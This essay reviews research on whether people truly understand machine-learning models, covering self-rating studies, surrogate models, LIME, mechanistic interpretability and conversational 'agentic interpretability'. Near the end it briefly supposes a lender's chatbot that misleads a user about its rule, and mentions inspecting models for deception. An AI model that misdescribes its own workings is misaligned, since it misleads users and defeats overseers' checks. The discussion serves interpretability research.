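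Discovering a specific gap in their knowledge can't be the whole reason people lower their ratings of their own understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers these ratings. Trying to explain a zip may make people more modest in general, in which case they could lower their rating for a can opener without discovering what they don't know about can openers.

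Since a decision rule is a procedure, people may judge their comprehension, in the strict sense, better than their understanding. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults assess their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. Marta checks part numbers every day and surely knows that she can do it. But someone who has cooked pasta many times has had plenty of feedback, while Omar has only read a card once, so he may judge his comprehension less accurately. If a researcher asks him "How well do you understand this rule?", his answer could be about deciding new cases or about the rule's purpose, so it would be better to ask about each separately.

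### An AI that predicts loan defaults

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method to explanations of a model. Their participants played private lenders on a lending website and tried to learn how an AI estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. This one had 100 trees and used seven facts about each borrower.

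The explanations were Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts that contributed to it. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked facts that raised the estimated risk above a starting value of 32%, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also load other requests and try out imaginary borrowers.

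Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 others took part online without a moderator. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the AI used, a 4 meant they knew the facts' relative importance, and a 7 meant they knew the effect of each value and how the facts interacted.

| When people rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
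|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group's average self-rating fell by 0.87 points between when participants explored the explanations and when they saw their results, and the online group's fell by 1.11. Of the 40 moderated participants, 25 ended with a lower rating, as did 77 of the 107 online. The online group's final average was below the 4.33 they had given themselves before seeing any explanations.

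The prediction test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would get about 1.9 right on average (6/5 + 2/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little. Taking the test did not significantly lower ratings in either group. People got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, apparently without realising it until they saw the AI's answers.

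Shapley values may encourage this mistake because they hide how facts interact. Under the loan rule, a guarantor matters only if the applicant has a clean record and a low income. A table of coloured cells would show that the guarantor matters more for some applicants than for others, but the reader would have to work out why. One of the six moderated participants who thought aloud as they explored decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other facts, then came across a borrower who didn't fit. Participants also remembered simple patterns, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, mattered too.

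The drop in ratings probably isn't all due to people correcting an illusion. No control group rated itself repeatedly without taking the test, and a poor result on a hard test is discouraging. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even if they got five of the eight questions right, which is far better than guessing. Some may have ended up underrating themselves.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

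The people interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* often read charts correctly but drew conclusions that the charts didn't support. An earlier study by the same team, *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), measured how common this is among 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. For 101 participants, the model was a logistic regression that used seven facts, such as age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI). For the other 99, it was a decision tree that used three. Both models were transparent, so the researchers could be sure the explanations were faithful.

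Everyone saw four kinds of explanation in random order, each for a different disease and a different person:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relied on each fact overall.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's prediction would change if two facts varied and the rest stayed the same.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction, such as a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29.
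- **Model architecture:** the tree itself, or the regression's equation with a table of its coefficients.

With each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information in the explanation. The other was about information missing from it, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For a decision surface, one statement of this second kind was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven facts, but the surface covered only those two. For feature importance, one was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk, but the bars showed only how much each fact mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

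| Explanation | Correct about information it contained | Correct about missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures are estimates calculated from the study's regression coefficients and the 39% for counterfactuals.)

Picking one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time. On statements about missing information, people scored below that rate with every explanation except the counterfactual. On average, they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Some may have been reluctant to choose it because it felt like giving up, so the scores could exaggerate how firmly people believed their mistaken conclusions.

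However, their confidence suggests that they weren't merely guessing. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 72.4 for statements about information in the explanation and 66.7 for statements about missing information. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't when the information was there, but less confident when it was missing. Those who were wrong about missing information must therefore have averaged above 66.7. The difference was statistically significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for the other two kinds of explanation.

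People who got more statements right about the information the explanations included did not do significantly better on the information they left out. People were less likely to notice what was missing when the model was a decision tree. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misinterpret explanations of a model that seems easy to understand.

They also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more misleading. Participants rated the decision surface easiest, 2.3 points above the model architecture on a seven-point scale, and feature importance second. These two also had the lowest scores for missing information. But four explanations are a small basis for a general rule, and the clearest difference is that people did better with counterfactuals than with the other three. Participants were also least satisfied with the amount of detail in counterfactuals.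 Perhaps a counterfactual, being a single sentence, is so obviously incomplete that people read less into it.

The wording of the statements may also explain some of the differences, because each explanation had only one statement of each type. For the decision tree, the statement about missing information was that blood pressure had the most impact on one person's prediction. A participant who had the whole tree could trace how each fact affected that person. Whether that shows which fact had the most impact depends on what "impact" means, so people might reasonably have thought they could tell. The decision surface doesn't have this problem, because five of the seven facts were missing from the map.

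### What self-ratings can measure

Developers often ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying, because this is much less work than testing them. These ratings can replace a test only if they rise and fall with what people can do. Chromik and colleagues' participants rated themselves above the middle of the scale and then got most of the questions wrong, and Hase and Bansal found little sign that explanations with higher ratings led to better predictions. In the disease study, how easy people found an explanation predicted fairly well whether they could read it, but it poorly predicted whether they would over-interpret it.

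Suppose the lender asks Ruth and Omar to rate how well they understand the loan rule, on a scale up to seven. Omar's summary, "it looks at whether you can pay", seems complete to him, so he gives himself six. Ruth can apply the whole rule but wonders why the income threshold is three times the repayment, so she gives herself five. If the lender used such ratings to choose between two explanations, it could pick the one that leaves more people, like Omar, confident in an incomplete summary.

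*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, since the two often don't match, and argues that scientists may also think they understand more than they do. Researchers who design an explanation are therefore not reliable judges of how well they understand the model either.

Self-ratings are still worth collecting to predict whether people will use a system or contest its decisions, because people act on how well they think they understand it. An applicant may accept a refusal if she feels that she understands it, but complain or take her business elsewhere if she feels confused. A doctor who finds a model baffling may refuse to use it, even if she would do well on a test of her understanding.

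People's ratings of their own understanding may help predict what they will do, but that isn't a reason to treat the ratings as evidence of comprehension. Feeling that they understand a decision isn't enough for people to contest it successfully. If the lender refuses Omar because of a missed payment, he may feel he understands and appeal with a letter from a guarantor, which makes no difference under the lender's rule. He would have done better to check whether the lender's record of the missed payment was correct. His self-rating might help the lender predict that he will appeal, but only a test of his comprehension would show that he will appeal on the wrong grounds.

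### Fluent explanations from language models

A clear explanation can make people overconfident. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. Because they can follow what happens, they assume they also know the mechanism behind it. Language models can produce such explanations on any subject within seconds. In Hong and Roth's January study, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

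*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes another risk, that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. The essay predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as this information becomes easier to get, but it supports the prediction with an argument rather than an experiment. A customer who can ask a chatbot for the loan rule at any time may feel that she already knows it. A researcher can test whether she does by asking her to decide a case without the chatbot.

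Conversation can also help people learn. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that handles text and images to answer questions about explanations of image classifiers. They divided 60 people into three equal groups. One group talked to this model, another talked to the model without the extra training, and the third read about the explanations on their own. The researchers measured comprehension, trust and willingness to use the explanations before and after, and all three improved most in the group that talked to the trained model.

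Although average comprehension and trust both rose, people's confidence may not have become more accurate, because the people who gained the most trust could be the ones who learned the least. People may also have trusted some false answers. Zhang and colleagues used a filter to keep false statements out of the training conversations, and it classified 79.5% of test sentences correctly, so it would have let some false statements through.

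### Does reproducing the rule first correct people's confidence?

If writing an explanation exposes its gaps, people might rate their understanding more accurately after writing down how a model works. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on how hard they try. With a moderator present, 19 of 40 people lowered their ratings after writing, and the average fell by 0.65 points. Online, only 27 of 107 did, and the average fell by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. The moderated group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 online. However, the two groups also came from different places, so the moderator may not account for the difference.

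Showing people their mistakes worked in both groups. People can be satisfied with a vague account they have written, but they can't easily ignore a list of their wrong predictions. 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group agreed that the whole procedure had helped them assess their own understanding.

Participants wrote only 50 to 100 words about a forest of 100 trees, so none of them could have reproduced the model. The task would reveal more if the model were a short rule. If Omar had to write down the lender's three questions in order, along with the answers that end the process, he would probably get stuck at the first question.

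A researcher could find out whether this improves his judgement by having half of a group write the rule from memory while the other half reread the card. Everyone would then predict how many of eight new applicants they would get right, and take the test. If Omar predicted seven and got five, he would have overestimated his score by two. The researcher would have to compare both the scores and the errors in people's predictions, because writing the rule from memory might also help people remember it.

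## What can people comprehend of a model too large to hold in the head?

With some practice, Omar could write out the lender's three questions from memory. Nobody could do that for a large neural network, which may have hundreds of billions of connections, each with its own weight. A person doing one multiplication a second, nonstop, would need more than 3,000 years to work through a hundred billion of them once. A person therefore can't achieve strict comprehension of the whole network. Researchers have suggested smaller things a person could take away instead: a simpler imitation of the network, an account of one part of it, the knowledge it contains about its subject, or whatever the person can learn by conversing with it.

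### Fitting a surrogate

To fit a surrogate, a developer runs many cases through the opaque model, records the outputs and trains a simple model to predict them, without using the true answers. So if the lender's network approves a borrower who later defaults, a good surrogate approves him too. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Andrés Páez writes the aim as *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*), where *f* is the opaque model, *M* is the surrogate and *x* is a case.

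Some surrogates approximate a model only for cases similar to a given one. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how LIME builds them. LIME makes altered copies of a loan application, with a different salary or debt for instance, and runs each copy through the opaque model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily.

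Developers usually score a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original, but a high average can hide a bad failure. Suppose the lender's three-question card is a surrogate, and the network also refuses every self-employed applicant who has no guarantor. The lender compares the two on 1,000 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Card and network agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 | 20 | 33% |
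| Everyone else | 940 | 930 | 99% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Forty of the self-employed applicants have a clean record, a high income and no guarantor, so the card approves them but the network refuses them. If a self-employed neighbour asks Ruth about his chances and she uses the card to answer, she is less likely to be right than if she tossed a coin, and nothing on the card indicates this.

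Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) recommend in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that developers decide which groups and borderline cases to check and how much disagreement to accept, then tell people where the surrogate is unreliable. The lender could also add a question about self-employment, which would raise agreement to 99%. But a real network may have hundreds of such exceptions, and each correction gives Ruth more to remember.

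One of Páez's examples of a simple model is a decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes. In a test, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with this tree than with a list of rules. A simple model can also do the same job as an opaque one without imitating it. Páez's example is the bail score based on age and missed court dates, which performed as well as complex models although researchers had fitted it to court records and not to those models' outputs. But two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 defendants can disagree about as many as 200 of them. A judge who memorises the score has a good rule for bail, but may still predict the decisions of any of the complex models poorly.

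### Does the person comprehend the wrong model?

Ruth comprehends the card, but the network makes the decisions. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call what people get from such explanations "ersatz understanding", because it leaves them with a false impression that they understand the model. Fleisher restates the objection as an argument:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
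2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Surrogates therefore don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults. If the card matched the network perfectly, the lender could use the card instead of the network. But he denies that the faults rule out understanding, because good scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting each other. No real molecules are like that, and the law's predictions are poor in some conditions, but students who learn it still understand something about gases. Similarly, to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in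 which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually.

According to Fleisher, such deliberate falsehoods, or *idealisations*, can help by making a model simple enough to grasp, marking some factors as unimportant, and suppressing real influences so that one pattern stands out. He thinks LIME's simplifications do the same. When LIME greys out the animal in a photograph and leaves the snow, a developer can see that the classifier relies on the background.

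Páez had defended surrogates on similar grounds in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arguing that understanding need not rest on literal truth. A subway map distorts distances to make the network easy to follow, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who says that a model can be "true enough" for a purpose. For Páez, a surrogate is true enough when it fits the original closely enough and its intended users can comprehend it and know its limitations. He also warns that surrogates can leave people wrongly believing that they comprehend the original.

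In his later article, however, Páez denies that surrogates are idealisations of either standard kind. In the first kind, scientists simplify a problem because they can't yet do the full calculation, and hope to restore the missing detail later. A surrogate with all its detail restored would be the original network. In the second kind, scientists keep only the factors that cause a phenomenon. But many surrogates can fit a network equally well, so fit alone can't show which of them uses the network's real factors.

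Suppose one surrogate of the lender's network uses missed payments and another uses overdrafts, and both agree with the network equally often because the same people tend to have both problems. If Ruth learns the first and Omar learns the second, they would usually make the same prediction for a neighbour but give him different advice on how to improve his chances.

Páez concludes that surrogates are tools, valuable because they help people use a model and work out what would happen if things were different. Researchers can test whether a surrogate does this, but many don't test explanations on people. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included user studies.

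Fleisher's analogy is strongest when people know where a surrogate breaks down, as engineers do with the gas law, but Ruth doesn't know about the self-employed applicants. The analogy also helps less when a person needs the reason for a decision. Fleisher says that a lender who tells a refused applicant that his income was too low has failed him if something else drove the decision. He also concedes that methods such as LIME often disagree about which facts matter most, and that successful uses may be rare for now. His argument shows only that a surrogate can provide understanding, so the lender still has to find out whether this one does. It doesn't show that Ruth comprehends the network in the strict sense, and neither philosopher claims she would.

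### One region or one mechanism

Engineers can also describe part of a model exactly instead of imitating all of it roughly. Suppose they find that the network approves every applicant with a clean record, a guarantor and an income above four times the repayment, and that 300 of the 1,000 applicants fit this description. Ruth could remember this rule and predict those 300 decisions without a mistake. She would also have to remember where the rule stops applying, and answer "I don't know" about the other 700. The engineers can check the rule on as many invented applicants as they like.

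An explanation of how one fact affects a decision gives people less to keep in mind. LIME treats a fact as unimportant if small changes to it make little difference, even if a large change would reverse the decision. Fleisher defends this because small changes are the easiest for an applicant to make. Páez objects that people who know only these local effects have a collection of separate correlations. They can't reason reliably about new combinations of changes without some understanding of how the whole model works. The reported effects can also be unstable. In one study he cites, researchers added a constant to the input data, which didn't affect the model's performance but caused several explanation methods to give incorrect results.

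Another approach is to look for the mechanisms inside a network, which is the aim of *mechanistic interpretability*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four requirements for an explanation of this kind:

- **Model-level:** it explains the neural network itself, and not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
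- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces the steps from input to output without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show that it is wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match what happens at each layer.

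Suppose a network has learned to check Marta's part numbers. Marta triples the second and fourth digits and adds the other two, so for 4172 she gets 20. The network might instead multiply the second and fourth digits by seven and subtract them from the other two, which gives 4 + 7 − 7 − 14 = −10. Both methods accept the number because both results are multiples of ten. The two methods always agree, because their totals differ by ten times the sum of the second and fourth digits. Marta's rule therefore predicts every decision the network makes but gets the network's steps wrong. If an engineer damaged the part of the network that multiplies by seven, it would not help explain what had gone wrong.

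An explanation needn't cover everything a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a chosen range of inputs, and argue that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. A person who learns one mechanism therefore needs to know which inputs the explanation covers and how precise it is.

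People may be unable to understand some mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use *alien concepts* to mean those that matter to a model's computation but that nobody can translate into human terms. They call the opposite hope *explanatory optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some class of complexity that nobody has yet defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they present that form as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

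Even the strong form would leave most of the problem of size unsolved, because it allows people as much time as they need, memory devices and other tools. A team could use thousands of pages of notes to understand every mechanism in a network, though no member could remember more than a few of those pages.

### Everything the best Go program knows

Perhaps people could learn what a model has learned about its subject and leave its calculations to the computer. In *Challenge*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Filan (2021) challenged readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan thought it was important to understand the computation inside the most advanced networks, which people basically didn't understand, and wanted a concrete place to start.

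Knowing what the program knows is different from playing as well as it does. In *All of weathersystems's Comments + Replies*, Filan says that someone could plausibly play an even game against the program without knowing everything it knows. Asked whether someone with all of its knowledge could play it evenly, Filan imagines so, but adds that the program's ability to do more computation complicates the question.

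Readers had trouble saying what would count as success. One suggested predicting the program's every move and scoring the predictions with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities a person gives and what happens, where zero is perfect. Someone who gives a 70% chance to a move that the program then plays is off by 0.3, so that prediction scores 0.09. The same reader would have banned strategies such as running a second copy of the program, or memorising its source code and tracing through it in one's head. But tracing the code from memory is comprehension in the strict sense, so the challenge would be to predict the program without comprehending it.

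A critic in the comments doubted that an athlete's trained instincts could be turned into statements, and wrote that stating everything a complex model knows might be just as unmanageable. The critic added that it could also amount to reviving an older kind of AI, in which people wrote a program's knowledge as explicit rules. Filan replied that the statements could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y", but agreed that this would take a massive effort, probably at least ten person-years.

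Even if Filan is right about the form, the list could be too long to learn. If it had 100,000 rules, memorising ten a day would take 27 years. The rules would also conflict in many positions, and the player would have to judge which mattered more. The program weighs them using its network and its search, and the list might not convey how. The AlphaZero study covered only three or four concepts for each grandmaster.

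Another reader liked the goal in what they called a lazy sense. They imagined a system that could correctly explain any move or principle as the program understood it, but did not believe they could know all of it at once. Such a system would be very useful, but someone who relies on it would still need to consult it, like a customer who needs the lender's card in view.

### Letting the model teach

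Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model take the initiative in a long conversation to help a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and the person gradually forms a better picture of the model. They contrast this *agentic interpretability* with *inspective* methods, which examine a model's internals.

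One of their imagined examples is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. It could also use new words for ideas that no human term fits. A related technique adds a word to a language model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as its concept of a good answer, which can differ from a person's.

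Kim and colleagues suggest testing what someone has learned with a form of forward simulation. For example, after reading a model's explanation that it rates flowery answers more highly, a user predicts which new answers it will rate highly. A researcher could add a delay before the predictions to see what the user remembers.

Kim and colleagues accept that conversation trades completeness for interactivity, so important behaviour may never come up. The model may also describe itself unreliably. They compare the model to native speakers, who can talk fluently but struggle to state the grammar they are using. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations of single answers barely improved people's predictions, and a longer conversation won't help if the model lacks the information. It might help if the user tries new cases during the conversation and works with the model to revise the explanation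 when it fails.

A model that misleads people is a more serious problem. Suppose the lender's chatbot tells Ruth that only income matters, sets her practice cases and marks her answers by that rule. She could get full marks and remember the rule perfectly, even though the lender doesn't use it. So the researcher has to choose the test cases without the chatbot's help and mark her answers against the network's actual decisions.

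Kim and colleagues think inspective methods may be a better fit for high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for deception. They also imagine, but have not tested, combining inspection with conversation in "open-model surgery", which they compare to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery. Researchers would alter a model's internal workings while it explained the effects, and look for contradictions between its explanation and what they observed. A contradiction might reveal deception, but an honest model could also produce one by describing its own workings inaccurately.

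Conversations are also hard to compare, because each person's replies change what comes next. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for some tests, but these stand-ins could largely bypass the explanations, a problem Poché and colleagues found. Because a conversation leaves no single explanation for other people to check, Kim and colleagues would have the model write a summary at the end.

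### Making understanding a design requirement

Developers usually add these substitutes to a finished model. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed making human understanding a requirement from the start of a design, even when it doesn't improve the system's results. They give the example of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's AI produced and the company released in October 2026. A proof that a computer finds and checks can be correct without anyone understanding it, but people may still want to understand it.

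Zhu and colleagues propose that developers write down who needs to understand what, why, in how much depth and with what support, and what would count as evidence that they understand it. The system's structure would then have to meet these requirements. In one of their designs, an AI repairs a fault, and the repair goes into use once it has passed its checks. An engineer reconstructs the fault in a separate environment, at a human pace. Zhu and colleagues warn that this learning can be postponed indefinitely unless someone is responsible for it. If the engineer needs to understand the fault before making the next decision, the learning has to come first.

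Another design divides the knowledge among several people. When one team hands a system over to another, the new team has to show that it can find and combine the relevant expertise, apply it, and say what remains unclear. A group can understand more this way than any of its members could, but strict comprehension of a large network remains impractical. A thousand people sharing the arithmetic for a hundred billion connections would need about three years to work through it once.

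Zhu and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hypothetical cases, one about an energy storage material and one about public investment, and they judge the designs themselves. They have not measured whether the approach helps anyone understand more. Their requirement to state what support people may use is still helpful, because a developer must then decide whether people may consult an explanation or must remember it. If the lender wants customers to remember its rule, it would have to ask them to decide new cases a week later without the card, and check their answers against the network's decisions.
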